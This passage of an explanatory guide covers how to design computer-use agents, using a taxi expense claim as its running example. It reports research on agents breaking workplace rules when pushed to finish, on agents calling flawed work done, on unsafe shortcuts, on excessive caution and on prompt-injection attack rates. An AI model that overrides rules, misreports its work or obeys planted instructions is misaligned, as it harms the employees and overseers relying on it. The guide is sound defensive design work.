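For a laptop screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, s is about 0.88. If "Submit" is at (1200, 800), the model sees it at (1056, 704), and the harness has to divide both coordinates by 0.88 before clicking. Without this step, the click lands 144 pixels too far left and 96 too high. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide lists clicks that always miss in the same direction as a symptom of this error. The model can make the opposite mistake. In Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' magnifier test, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B kept giving positions on the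 full screen instead of positions within the magnified part, and it failed every task.

With element labels, the harness gives the agent a line such as `button "Submit" [ref_4]`, and the agent asks to click ref_4. The label still works if a banner pushes the button down the page. Playwright is a library that controls browsers from code. Its *Keyboard & Mouse* documentation calls labels more reliable than coordinates for most web applications, but recommends coordinates for drawings, maps, custom controls that the tree doesn't describe, and precise drags.

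Labels can go out of date, though. If entering the account code reloads the form with an extra button and the harness renumbers everything, ref_4 might now refer to "Delete draft". Anthropic tells developers not to reuse or renumber labels until the tab has moved to a new page, and to return an error for any label the harness no longer recognises. The agent then reads the page again instead of clicking the wrong thing.

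The designer can let the agent use both labels and coordinates in the same task. Anthropic's browser tool accepts both, so the agent could fill in the claim form by label and use coordinates for a receipt viewer drawn on a canvas. BrowserGym lets researchers choose which kinds of action the agent has, and *WorkArena* describes three options: actions based on element labels, actions based on coordinates, and any Python code.

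### Rare gestures, waiting and finishing

Clicking and typing cover most of the taxi claim and most of what agents practise. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined failures by advanced models and found signs that a fairly small share of complex, varied interactions caused a disproportionate share of the failures. The Microsoft-led team suspects that models have seen too few examples of these interactions. Its test, CUActSpot, therefore includes dragging and drawing as well as clicking, and covers text, tables, canvases and natural images as well as ordinary buttons. A 4-billion-parameter model that the team trained on artificially generated examples did better than open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters. This result is consistent with the team's suspicion but doesn't rule out other causes.

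People who can't drag have trouble with the same tasks. In one of Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' tasks, participants had to record part of the screen. All eight sighted participants selected the area by dragging, while all eight blind and low-vision participants failed because the keyboard method required complicated shortcuts that they didn't know. Before choosing the tools, the designer should look for rare gestures in the step table. If there is a drag, the designer should check whether a menu or a shortcut does the same job, and test the drag separately if nothing does.

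Waiting should have its own row as well. A person waits without thinking about it, but an agent that clicks "Attach" and immediately clicks "Submit" may send the claim before the receipt has finished uploading. Every list in the table has a wait action. Anthropic's desktop tool allows up to 300 seconds, Google's waits for one second unless the model sets a longer wait, and OpenAI's sample code always waits for two. A fixed pause may end before the upload does, so it is better for the agent to wait and then look for the evidence in the last column of the step table, which for the receipt is the file name on the form.

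Agents also differ in how they finish. With Anthropic's and Google's tools, the loop ends when the model replies in text without requesting another action. Qwen-UI-Agent has to issue "terminate" and mark the task as a success or a failure, and it has a separate action for questions. An explicit ending is easier for a harness to handle, because a text reply might mean the agent submitted the claim, gave up, or had a question.

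The step limits in sample code are often too low for real work. Anthropic's example allows ten rounds and Google's allows five. The taxi claim has 13 rows, some of which take several rounds, so an agent with either limit would probably stop before it reached "Submit".

### Several actions in one step

An agent that looks at the screen after every click is slow. Many providers therefore allow batching, in which the model requests several actions at once and the harness carries them out in order. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* writes the output of step t as a sequence instead of a single action:

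aₜ = (aₜ⁽¹⁾, aₜ⁽²⁾, …, aₜ⁽ᴷ⁾)

K is the number of actions in the batch, and K = 1 gives the ordinary loop. In the taxi claim, one step might be a batch of five actions: click the amount field, type 48.20, click the account-code field, type the code and take a screenshot.

Batching is common in practice. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reports that over 40% of the agent's outputs on computer tasks were batches. On OSWorld 2.0 the agent used 58% fewer steps per task than one competing model and 22% fewer than another. Those models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be due to batching alone.

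Batching is risky because the agent plans the whole batch from one view of the screen. If the first click misses the amount field, the fare may end up somewhere else. Anthropic's rule is to stop at the first failed action and tell the model that the remaining ones didn't run. This helps only when the harness can detect the failure. If a click lands on the wrong field, the harness records it as a success and runs the rest of the batch.

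A sensible rule is to batch actions only if a person could do them without checking the screen in between. The agent can batch entering the date, amount and code, but not "Submit", because row 4.1 requires a comparison first. If a person has to approve certain actions, Anthropic says the harness should check before each action in a batch, not once for the whole batch.

### What happens when only the interface changes

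The same model can do much better or worse with a different view or a different set of tools. *AgentOccam* (2024) was an early attempt to use this systematically. It produced a strong web agent by leaving the language model alone and changing what went in and what came out:

π( g(aₜ) | hₜ ) = π_LLM( aₜ | f(hₜ) )

Here hₜ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The function f rewrites that history before the model reads it, for example by simplifying a page. The function g turns the model's answer into a command that the website accepts. Both are fixed rules, so any improvement comes from the interface rather than from more training.

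The idea is hard to test cleanly. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of tedious web tasks, ran AgentOccam with 8 actions and BrowserGym with 15. AgentOccam's eight include actions for making and abandoning plans, so a difference in the two agents' performance wouldn't show that eight actions are better than fifteen.

Another approach is to give the agent better information about the rules of the software. *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (2025) describes ALIGN, a system that places a thin layer of code between the agent and its environment. One part of the layer gives the agent the rules at the start, including which actions must come before others. The other adds an explanation to each observation so the agent can distinguish situations that would otherwise look the same. The agent's own logic and the environment stay the same.

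For the taxi claim, the equivalent would be a note at the start that the form accepts a receipt only after the employee has chosen an account code, and the message "Attach is unavailable: no account code" if the agent tries too early. Most people would learn this rule from one failed attempt. An agent that starts every claim with no memory of the last one would have to relearn it each time, so the note takes little effort and is probably worth adding.

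Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' keyboard test is the clearest warning against taking too much away from an agent. The success rate fell by nearly half when the agent lost one device, although the instructions and step limit also changed.

### An office test with screenshots and 17 tools

Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on how much an agent needs. The company, which tests AI models independently, gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Each task came with a short brief and one or more files in a real OneDrive folder. The agent edited and saved the files, then a program without an AI model checked them item by item and gave partial credit.

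The agents saw only screenshots. They had no accessibility tree, no text from inside the documents and no direct access to the files. Their 17 tools were:

| Group | Tools |
|---|---|
| Look | Take a screenshot, search the page, get the page's address |
| Click | Click, double-click, right-click |
| Type | Send keys |
| Move | Open an address, return to the previous page, reload, scroll, pause |
| Tabs | See which tabs are open, change to another, close one |
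| Finish and batch | Declare the work finished, send a group of actions together |

The agent had no drag, hover or zoom actions. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, plus 50 if the agent had to produce a second file, and each had a two-hour limit.

With this modest set, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the three GPT models scored at least 99.5%. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but found no fair version that separated the best models on browser use.

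In the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. Terra, Opus, Sol and two other models lost no points through errors in clicking, typing or saving. A designer with limited time should therefore spend more of it on improving what the agent sees than on adding actions.

Trying again didn't help much. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt. If an agent reads a smudged 48.20 as 43.20, it may well read it the same way next time. A different view, such as a closer image or the text of the receipt, is more likely to reveal the mistake than a second look at the same screenshot. The test didn't measure how much a zoom tool would have helped, because none of the agents had one.

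In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agents still reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Their instructions were to finish only when they believed the work was complete, so they presumably missed most of these errors. In the taxi claim, the message "Done, I submitted it for $48.20" is therefore weak evidence of success, and the claim number and saved amount are better evidence.

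When Artificial Analysis repeated the tasks with tools for running code instead of the browser, the leading models scored two to three points higher. The cost per attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087 for Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus. On a further 25 banking tasks, which were much longer, code reduced Terra's costs by about 80%.

"Solved" applies only to these tasks and these models. Weaker models still did worse, and a grader that checks saved files can't detect when an agent should have stopped to ask a question. But the test shows that an agent can do a wide range of office work without a long list of actions.

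### Choosing the smallest set that covers the steps

A short list of actions uses fewer tokens and leaves less to go wrong. Anthropic's 17 desktop actions add about 4,500 tokens to a request before the agent has done anything, and switching off zoom saves about 410. In one OpenAI exercise, the harness allows only screenshots and a left click on one part of the page, and blocks everything else. That is too strict for an expense claim, which needs typing and several pages, but it is a useful starting point.

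The step table leads to a suitable set as follows:

1. For each fact in the "must know" column, find the cheapest view that contains it. Open that view and look. If 48.20 isn't in the accessibility tree, the agent needs an image of the receipt.
2. Match each primitive action to a tool. Where there is no direct match, as with choosing a file to attach, find a tool that has the same effect.
3. Add the things people do without listing them: waiting, going back after a wrong turn, asking a question and finishing.
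4. Switch off every other tool. Anthropic and Google both let developers withhold individual actions, so the model never receives the option.
5. Do the task once by hand, using only the chosen views and tools. A person who gets stuck has found a gap that would stop the agent too.
6. Run the agent on several claims and sort its failures into facts it never received, facts it misread and actions it lacked. Change only the part responsible.

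For the taxi claim, 13 of the 31 actions in Anthropic's browser tool should be enough. Four let the agent see the page: the accessibility tree, page text, screenshots and zoom. The other nine load a page, open a tab, switch tabs, click, type, press a key, scroll, wait and upload a file. The designer has to switch on the upload tool and add a tool for asking the employee a question. The harness also has to give the agent the downloaded receipt's location, because the upload tool needs it and a browser agent can't open the downloads folder to find it.

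## Turning the steps into permissions, limits and confirmations

An agent that can fill in the claim form with its click and type tools can also use them to delete last month's claim, email the whole company, or change the bank account that reimbursements go to. Without those tools, it couldn't file the taxi claim either. The designer has to decide where and when the agent may use each tool, and the step table already contains most of the information needed to do so.

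### From a row to a rule

For each row, the designer asks which site, account or file the step touches, whether the agent only reads or also changes something there, whether anyone could undo the change, and whether a person has to approve it first. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes delegated authority as a range from giving advice, through reversible actions that a person approves, to changing things directly. One agent can have different levels of authority within a single task, so it makes sense to set the level row by row.

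| Step | Site, account or file | Access | Can someone undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Find the email | Employee's mailbox | Read | Nothing changes | Allow |
| 1.2 Read the total | The receipt email | Read | Yes, mark it as unread | Allow |
| 1.3 Save the receipt | One folder for this claim | Write | Yes, delete the file | Allow one file, from that email only |
| 2.1–2.2 Find the account code | Policy page | Read | Nothing changes | Allow |
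| 3.1 Start a claim | Employee's own claims | Write | Yes, delete the draft | Allow one draft; stop if the ride is already on a claim |
| 3.2–3.3 Enter the date, amount and code | That draft | Write | Yes, until submission | Allow |
| 3.4 Attach the receipt | That draft and the claim folder | Write | Mostly, but the system may keep a copy | Allow only the file from step 1.3 |
| 4.1 Compare the form with its sources | Receipt, policy page, draft | Read | Nothing changes | Allow |
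| 4.2 Look for new email | Inbox | Read | Yes, mark it as unread | Allow |
| 4.3 Ask about a conflict | Chat with the employee | Write | No | Allow messages to the employee; get approval before messaging anyone else |
| 4.4 Submit | That draft | Write | Only if the approver sends it back | Get the employee's approval |
| Anything else | | | | Block and report |

The last row matters most, because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. It also covers actions that seem like tidying up. For example, an employee can delete a bad draft, but the agent can't, because no row allows deletion.

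Read access needs limits as well. An agent that can search the mailbox for "taxi" can also find medical appointments and salary letters, and it could copy what it finds anywhere it can write. Without the restriction on step 3.4, the agent could attach any file on the computer to a claim that other people will open.

### Limits on steps, time and money

Permissions don't stop an agent from doing an allowed thing for too long. These invented limits assume that a successful test run takes about 40 steps and six minutes:

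| Limit | Setting | When the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 80 | Save the draft and report |
| Running time | 15 minutes, not counting time spent waiting for the employee | Save the draft and report |
| Same action failing | 3 times in a row | Ask the employee |
| Model costs | $1 | Save the draft and report |
| Amount claimed | The total on the receipt, up to $100 | Ask the employee |
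| Submissions | 1 | Block any more |

The cost limit should be based on test runs with the chosen model. In the office test described earlier, one attempt cost $0.17 with one leading model and $2.90 with another. A $1 cap would be enough for the cheaper model but would stop the more expensive one partway through.

A limit can also do damage if it stops the agent at the wrong moment. Suppose the agent presses "Submit" on step 80 and the harness stops it before it has read the claim number. The draft is gone, the run has left no record that the submission succeeded, and a second run might claim the same fare again. The harness should allow a few extra steps after a submission to read the result, and every new run should begin by checking the list of past claims.

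### Why a rule about clicking isn't enough

"Get approval before submitting" is easy to write in a table but hard to enforce, because an agent doesn't issue an action called "submit a claim". It issues a click at, say, (1152, 720), which might open a calendar on one page and file the claim on the next. A useful rule has to refer to the action, its target and the state of the page:

| Action | Target | State of the page | Rule |
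|---|---|---|---|
| Click | "Submit" | Search box on the policy page | Allow |
| Click | "Submit" | Complete draft for $48.20 | Get approval |
| Click | "Submit" | Draft with no receipt | Block |
| Press Enter | Amount field | Complete draft for $48.20 | Get approval, because Enter submits many forms |

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGuard*, a safety test for computer-use agents, write the same judgment as a function:

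(u, sₜ₋₁, aₜ) → allowed, unrelated or unsafe

Here u is the user's original instruction, sₜ₋₁ is the screen just before the action, and aₜ is the proposed action. The instruction is included because a click that suits one request may be wrong for another. "Unrelated" covers harmless actions that don't help with the task, such as opening a weather page halfway through the claim.

The harness also has to identify the target of each click. If the agent clicks by element label, the harness can look up the name of the button. If the agent clicks by coordinates, the harness has to find the element at that position, and on a canvas there may not be one. The safest default is to ask for approval whenever the target is unknown. The harness should look up the target immediately before the click, in case the page has changed since the agent last saw it.

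A harness that controls the browser can also hold the network request that files a claim until someone approves it, whichever click or key press triggered the request. Zhu and Cai similarly note that an API call names the operation and its arguments, so the service can check both before acting.

### Prompts, harnesses and account rights

A designer can write a rule in the agent's prompt, build it into the harness, or enforce it through the permissions on the agent's account. The prompt is the easiest and most flexible place for a rule. "Ask if the receipt looks altered" takes one line in a prompt but would be very hard to express as code. However, a model can break a rule in its prompt.

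Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, measured how often this happens. They built 97 work scenarios in which an agent can't finish the job without breaking a rule. For example, the user asks the agent to make a payment that still lacks a second signature. In one version the user states the rule in the request, and in another the rule is in an internal document that the task points to. The researchers also compared ordinary runs with runs in which the harness told the agent to keep going until it had finished, and sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early. These are the average shares of runs in which 12 open models broke the rule:

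| Where the rule was | Ordinary run | Told to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rule before breaking it. In runs where the agent had to keep going, 98.3% of document-rule violations happened after the rule had appeared in a tool result. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning beforehand. The most common way of breaking a rule was to use an exception meant for emergencies after finding the normal route blocked. An expense form may have a similar exception, such as a box to tick for a lost receipt, so the designer should decide in advance whether the agent may use it.

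The models varied widely around these averages. When the rules were in documents and the models were told to keep going, the worst model broke 89.7% of the rules and the best broke 1.0%. The test included no closed models, and each model attempted each task once per condition. A designer should test the particular model they plan to use, since it may be far from the average.

Given these results, the prompt for the taxi claim should state the important rules from the policy page, since agents kept rules far more often when the user stated them. It should also say that the agent can finish by saving a draft with a question attached. Half of the extra violations happened before the harness had sent any reminder, so a single line at the start telling the agent to finish at all costs may be enough to cause violations.

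The harness can enforce a rule even when the model would break it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates, which check each tool call before it takes effect. On airline tasks in τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the gates improved results, raising a standard measure of consistency from 0.51 to 0.67. This measure is the share of tasks an agent completes in all five of five attempts, divided by its success rate on a single attempt. When a gate blocked an improper cancellation, which would have failed the task, the agent could still look for a permitted solution. On retail tasks, results were slightly worse with the gates, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When an agent works through a screen, a gate like this is only as reliable as the harness's identification of each action's target.

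Account rights are the strictest option. If the expense system lets an employee name a delegate who can prepare claims but not submit them, an agent signed in as the delegate can't submit a claim, whatever mistakes it makes. But account rights are too coarse for some limits. They can keep the agent out of other people's claims, but they can't require the amount to match the receipt.

A sensible approach is to enforce each rule through the account where possible and through the harness otherwise, leaving only matters of judgment to the prompt. For the taxi claim, the account would block access to colleagues' claims, the harness would restrict the attachment and hold the submission for confirmation, and the prompt would explain how to choose the code.

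### How current products ask and hand over

Makers of browser agents use similar controls but differ on what needs approval. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In manual mode, the agent asks before each action, except in the older side panel, where the user approves a plan at the start and the agent works within it. In automatic mode, the default in the newer side panel, the agent screens its own actions, blocks those that look unsafe and asks when necessary. The third mode skips all approvals and checks.

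Users can also give the agent standing permission for a site, but it still has to ask before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization. Some actions are off limits in every mode, including making purchases or other financial transactions, creating accounts, permanently deleting anything, and following instructions found in emails or web pages. Companies can restrict the agent to a list of approved sites.

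In the taxi claim, the agent would have to stop at step 1.3 because that step downloads a file. Step 4.4 might be impossible if the product counts an expense claim as a financial transaction, a term the guide doesn't define. The guide also describes the mode without approvals as never pausing, but lists sensitive information among the things that need permission in every mode. A company should try its own workflow before relying on either statement.

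In Chrome, Google uses fixed checks for some of an agent's steps and a model's judgment for others. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the browser compares each address with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent goes to one. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password. Before purchases, messages and other consequential actions, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user complete the step. The word "try" is appropriate because a model may not recognise an unusual payment page, whereas the fixed check catches every site on the list.

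Both companies also have a model check proposed actions, but the two checkers receive different information. Chrome's checker, the User Alignment Critic, gets only a description of the proposed action and none of the unfiltered page content, so text on a page can't mislead it directly. Google Cloud describes the same design for business customers. Anthropic's automatic check can use the latest screenshot, according to *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*. The screenshot should help it distinguish one "Submit" button from another, but also exposes it to misleading content on the page. A checker without the page could probably detect that an agent was about to message a stranger, but might miss that the form contained 43.20 when the receipt showed 48.20.

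Passwords are the clearest case for handing control back to the person. Chrome's model has no direct access to stored passwords. OpenAI's 2025 agent turned to the user for login details and CAPTCHAs, and declined banking transactions altogether. If the employee has to sign in to the expense system partway through the claim, the harness should stop taking screenshots while they type. It should then take a new screenshot before the agent acts again, because the employee may have moved to a different page.

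### Scoring whether agents keep the rules

An ordinary success rate gives full credit to an agent that files the right claim after reading the employee's medical letters. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, were among the first to score rule-keeping together with success on web tasks. Their test attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks, or about eight per task. The rules cover:

- asking for consent
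- staying within permitted areas
- not inventing information or taking irreversible actions
- putting the organisation's rules above the user's wishes
- resisting planted instructions and protecting private data
- reporting errors

One of their examples is that an agent filing expenses must not make up a bank account.

The main score, completion under policy, gives credit for task t only if the agent finishes it without breaking a single rule:

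CuPₜ = Cₜ × 1[ Σ V = 0 ]

Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise. V counts the violations of each type, and the bracket equals 1 only when the total is zero. Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking any rules. The compliant completion rate was 18.2% on tasks with one rule and 7.1% on those with the most. The models are long out of date, but the effect of adding rules is probably more durable.

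This is partly because small failure rates add up across rules. If an agent keeps each of eight rules in 98% of runs, and failures are independent, it keeps all eight in 0.98⁸ ≈ 85% of runs and breaks at least one in about one run in seven.

The simulated user in Levy and colleagues' test approved every request, so the test can show whether an agent asked for consent, but not whether a real person would have noticed a mistake in the request.

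OSGuard examines ordinary requests with no attacker involved. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent could already complete and changed their surroundings to make 45 new tasks, each with a tempting but harmful shortcut and a safe way to finish. The agent completed 28 safely and 17 unsafely. The best checking model matched the human label on 79.9% of a separate set of 324 proposed actions, but it did much worse on actions taken from the altered tasks. When that model checked actions during the altered tasks, unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28. A checker that does well on isolated actions may therefore add little protection over a whole task.

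An agent can also score high on compliance while getting little done. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on customer-management software, and 165 of its 555 tasks include something the agent must not do or change. Nemotron Super 3 120B obeyed every prohibition on 95.2% of those tasks, the best result of any model, but ranked 14th of 16 overall. In Unfinished-Bench, one model often used no work tools, which kept some of its violations down.

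To detect excessive caution, Lee and colleagues included versions of every scenario without the rule, where the same action was permitted. Tests of the taxi claim should likewise include ordinary claims that the agent should complete, as well as a ride already on another claim and a receipt that conflicts with the card statement. The designer should run these tests with the real confirmations switched on. In one OSWorld demonstration that OpenAI published in 2025, the agent had full authority and was told not to ask for confirmation, which is very different from how the product worked.

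### What comes with a person's view and login

An agent that reads an employee's screen also reads whatever other people have put there. Parker calls prompt injection the main new threat to browser agents and notes that malicious sites, embedded content and user reviews can contain planted instructions. In the taxi claim, the mailbox is most exposed because anyone who knows the address can send text to it.

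The public figures on how often such attacks succeed are early. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that safeguards reduced the success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% in Anthropic's tests, and from 35.7% to zero for attacks aimed at browser-specific weaknesses. OpenAI wrote that its 2025 model detected all but one of the injections in an early internal session. Both companies have changed their products since, so these rates don't describe current agents.

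Even a much lower success rate would be a problem, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The designer should therefore assume that an attack will eventually succeed and limit what the agent could do afterwards.

Chrome's design sorts sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. Parker writes that the first version tracked only one set of sites, where the agent could read, click and type. For the taxi claim, the policy page would be read-only and the expense system writable. The mailbox is harder to classify because the agent has to click there to search and download, so the harness would have to block "Send" and "Delete" individually. Chrome also deliberately keeps the agent from seeing embedded content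 that comes from unrelated sites, so the agent sees less than the person does.

Defences against prompt injection can conflict with the need to follow workplace rules. An agent should ignore instructions on an ordinary web page but obey the policy page about taxis, which is also a web page. Training a model to trust the user's request above everything on the screen helps it resist injection, but might also make it more likely to ignore a rule in a document, as Lee and colleagues' agents did. The designer can reduce the conflict by naming the policy page in the prompt as the only source of account codes and limits.

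Some sites steer people through manipulative page design, such as boxes that are already ticked, a large coloured button for the expensive option, or a refusal link in small grey type. An agent using the same page encounters these too, and a detector for planted instructions won't catch them because the page contains no such instructions. OSGuard's shortcuts are similar in that they often take less effort than the safe route, but they use files and settings rather than sales tactics. Its results suggest that agents may be vulnerable to manipulative design, but don't measure how vulnerable.

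Checking the finished form before submitting it is a reasonable defence. If the claim form has a ticked box that the agent didn't tick, such as one that sends the money to a company card, the agent should ask about it first.

The employee's login is also a risk because it gives the agent all of the employee's authority. A manager's account may be able to approve other people's claims as well as file the manager's own. An everyday browser may also be signed in to a bank, a payroll site and many shops. Running the agent in a separate browser profile, signed in only to the mailbox, staff website and expense system, removes most of this authority without affecting the claim.

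### Whether a website has to let the agent in

The employer can decide whether agents may use its own systems, subject to its contracts with suppliers. On other companies' websites, the user's permission may not be enough. The main test case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected before Comet's release. In October 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, demanded that Perplexity stop its agents from covertly entering the store. Amazon sued the next month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

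A district court ordered a temporary ban in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the user accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's computer and sent back instructions, which didn't by itself amount to entering Amazon's systems. Smith was also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

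The decision gives only limited support to the idea that an agent has the same right to use a website as its user. It concerned a temporary ban, two anti-hacking laws and the evidence available at that stage. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then invoked those terms to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant. The block began on 20 September, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions Amazon's customers have agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use stored passwords without seeing them. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading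 the appeals court.

Identification was central to the Perplexity case too, because Comet didn't send Amazon the line of text identifying it as an agent. Until courts settle the contract question, a cautious designer will check each site's terms, have the agent identify itself, and treat a block as a reason to stop. If the law treats the user as the one visiting the site, the user may also be in breach when the agent violates the site's terms.

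### How often to ask

If the employee had to approve every action, a claim of 40 steps would need 40 approvals. At five seconds each, the employee would spend more than three minutes on approvals, and might have filed the claim faster by hand. People who see many harmless requests are also likely to stop reading them. Anthropic's prompt includes the option "Allow all for this website", so a tired user can end most of the interruptions with one click.

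Annett's rule for splitting steps also works for approvals, with two additions. Asking saves time on average when:

p × c × d > r

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, c is the time needed to fix it, d is the probability that the person notices the error, and r is the time they spend reviewing.

Asking an employee to approve every click in the draft can make them careless, so the approval before "Submit" becomes less useful. Suppose one claim in fifty is wrong, correcting it takes half an hour, and a careful employee catches 80% of errors in a 20-second review. The review saves 0.02 × 1,800 × 0.8 = 28.8 seconds on average, so it is worth doing. If constant requests have made the employee careless and they catch only 30% of errors, the review saves 10.8 seconds, which is less time than it takes.

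The same formula shows when the employer could stop asking. With a careful reviewer, the review takes more time than it saves once the error rate is below 20 / (1,800 × 0.8), or about 1.4%. The employer would need to see roughly 215 claims in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. This calculation counts only time, and an error that sends money to a stranger or exposes private data does far more harm than losing half an hour, so the employer should keep requiring approval for such actions even when errors are very rare.

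The quality of confirmation requests matters as much as their number. A request that says only "Allow click?" gives the employee nothing to check. A better one shows the receipt beside the date, amount and account code, and names the policy rule the agent applied. The employer can measure d by occasionally inserting a claim with a deliberate mistake and recording whether the employee notices. Zhu and Cai warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of effective control, and the same caution applies to an approval button.

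Finally, if the employee is in a meeting when the request arrives and doesn't reply, the harness should treat that as a refusal, save the draft, and leave the claim until the employee returns.

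## Turning the steps into a score

Permissions and approvals limit the damage an agent can do, but the employer also needs to know how often the agent files a correct claim. A tester can compare the agent's actions with a person's, check the claim it leaves in the expense system, or give credit for each part of the job it completes. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

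| Method | What the tester compares | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Action matching | Each action with the one a reference person took | Doing what that person did |
| Final-state check | The records, files and settings at the end with the required ones | Reaching the right result by any route |
| Checkpoints or subgoals | Separate conditions, at the end or along the way | Getting part of the job right |

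### Matching a person's next action

Action matching is the most literal way to turn human steps into a score, and many early tests of web agents used it. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, had crowdworkers propose and demonstrate 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. They saved every page along the way. In the test, a model received the task, a saved page and the earlier actions, and had to predict the next one. Deng and colleagues reported four scores:

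- **Element accuracy:** the share of steps in which the model picked the right button, field or link.
- **Operation F1:** how closely the type of action and any typed text matched the person's, word by word.
- **Step success rate:** the share of steps in which both the element and the operation were right.
- **Success rate:** the share of tasks in which every step was right.

On new tasks from familiar websites, the model with the best step success rate got 52.0% of steps right but completed only 5.2% of tasks. Most of that gap arises because a single wrong step fails the whole task. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of steps right would complete only about 0.9⁷·³ ≈ 46% of tasks of average length (7.3 steps).

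Operation F1 is easy to inflate. *Ponder & Press* (2024) reports that a model could score over 80% by answering "click" at every step, because most recorded actions were clicks. The step success rate is harder to inflate because the model must also choose the right element.

The bigger problem is that a recording contains only one route. Suppose the recording of a taxi claim has 20 actions, and the person starts by clicking the mailbox's search box and typing "taxi". The agent clicks the "Travel" folder instead, where the receipt is the top email. That would have found the email in a real mailbox, but it doesn't match the recording, so the agent loses the step. The tester then shows it the next saved page, with the cursor in the search box. The agent types "receipt", which would also have found the email, and loses another step. It matches the other 18 actions, so its step success rate is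 90%, but the two mismatches mean it fails the task.

Better matching helps a little. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that correcting for flaws in Mind2Web's scoring raised its agent's element accuracy and task success by an average of 8%.

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured how much it matters that each recording shows only one route. They scored agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks against the recordings, then ran the agents on the live websites while a person watched and judged the result.

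| Agent | Every action matches | At most one mismatch | Completed on the live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, which sees the page | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on demonstrations | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |

GPT-4V completed 34 tasks on the live sites but only 3 by strict matching. The ranking also changed, with FLAN-T5-XL the best of the three agents at matching and the worst on live sites, probably because it had learned the demonstrators' habits in training. The ranking is uncertain because it depends on a few tasks, and the researchers had to replace tasks that no longer worked on the live sites. But neither problem could explain the difference between 3 and 34.

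### Checking the result

Zhou and colleagues rejected action matching for WebArena because that method ignores other valid routes. If a task asks a question, WebArena compares the agent's answer with a correct one. Depending on the task, the answer must match exactly, contain certain words, or mean the same thing according to a language model, which can accept "2:58" for "2h58min". If the task changes something, a program inspects the website's database or pages. *WebChoreArena* kept these methods, along with a check of the web address where the agent finished.

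Xie and colleagues did the same for the desktop, with 134 evaluation functions for OSWorld's 369 tasks. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, a script checks the browser's cookie store for any that remain. If the task is to edit a spreadsheet, a script compares the file with a correct copy. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those only by reporting that it can't do them.

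These checks took about two hours per task to write. They can be wrong, so some benchmarks now have audited versions. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), for example, used WebArena-Verified, whose tasks and reference answers have been reviewed and whose evaluators always score the same result the same way.

For the taxi claim, the check follows from the end result in the step table:

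pass = exactly one new claim
  and status is "submitted"
  and date and amount match the receipt
  and account code matches the policy page
  and the attachment is the receipt

An agent passes whether it searched the mailbox, opened the "Travel" folder or called an API. But it also passes if it did something harmful on the way:

| Harmful detour | What remains at the end | Where a tester could find it |
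|---|---|---|
| Deletes last month's claim to clear a warning | A missing claim | All the employee's claims, before and after |
| Emails the whole company to ask for the code | A sent message | The "Sent" folder, before and after |
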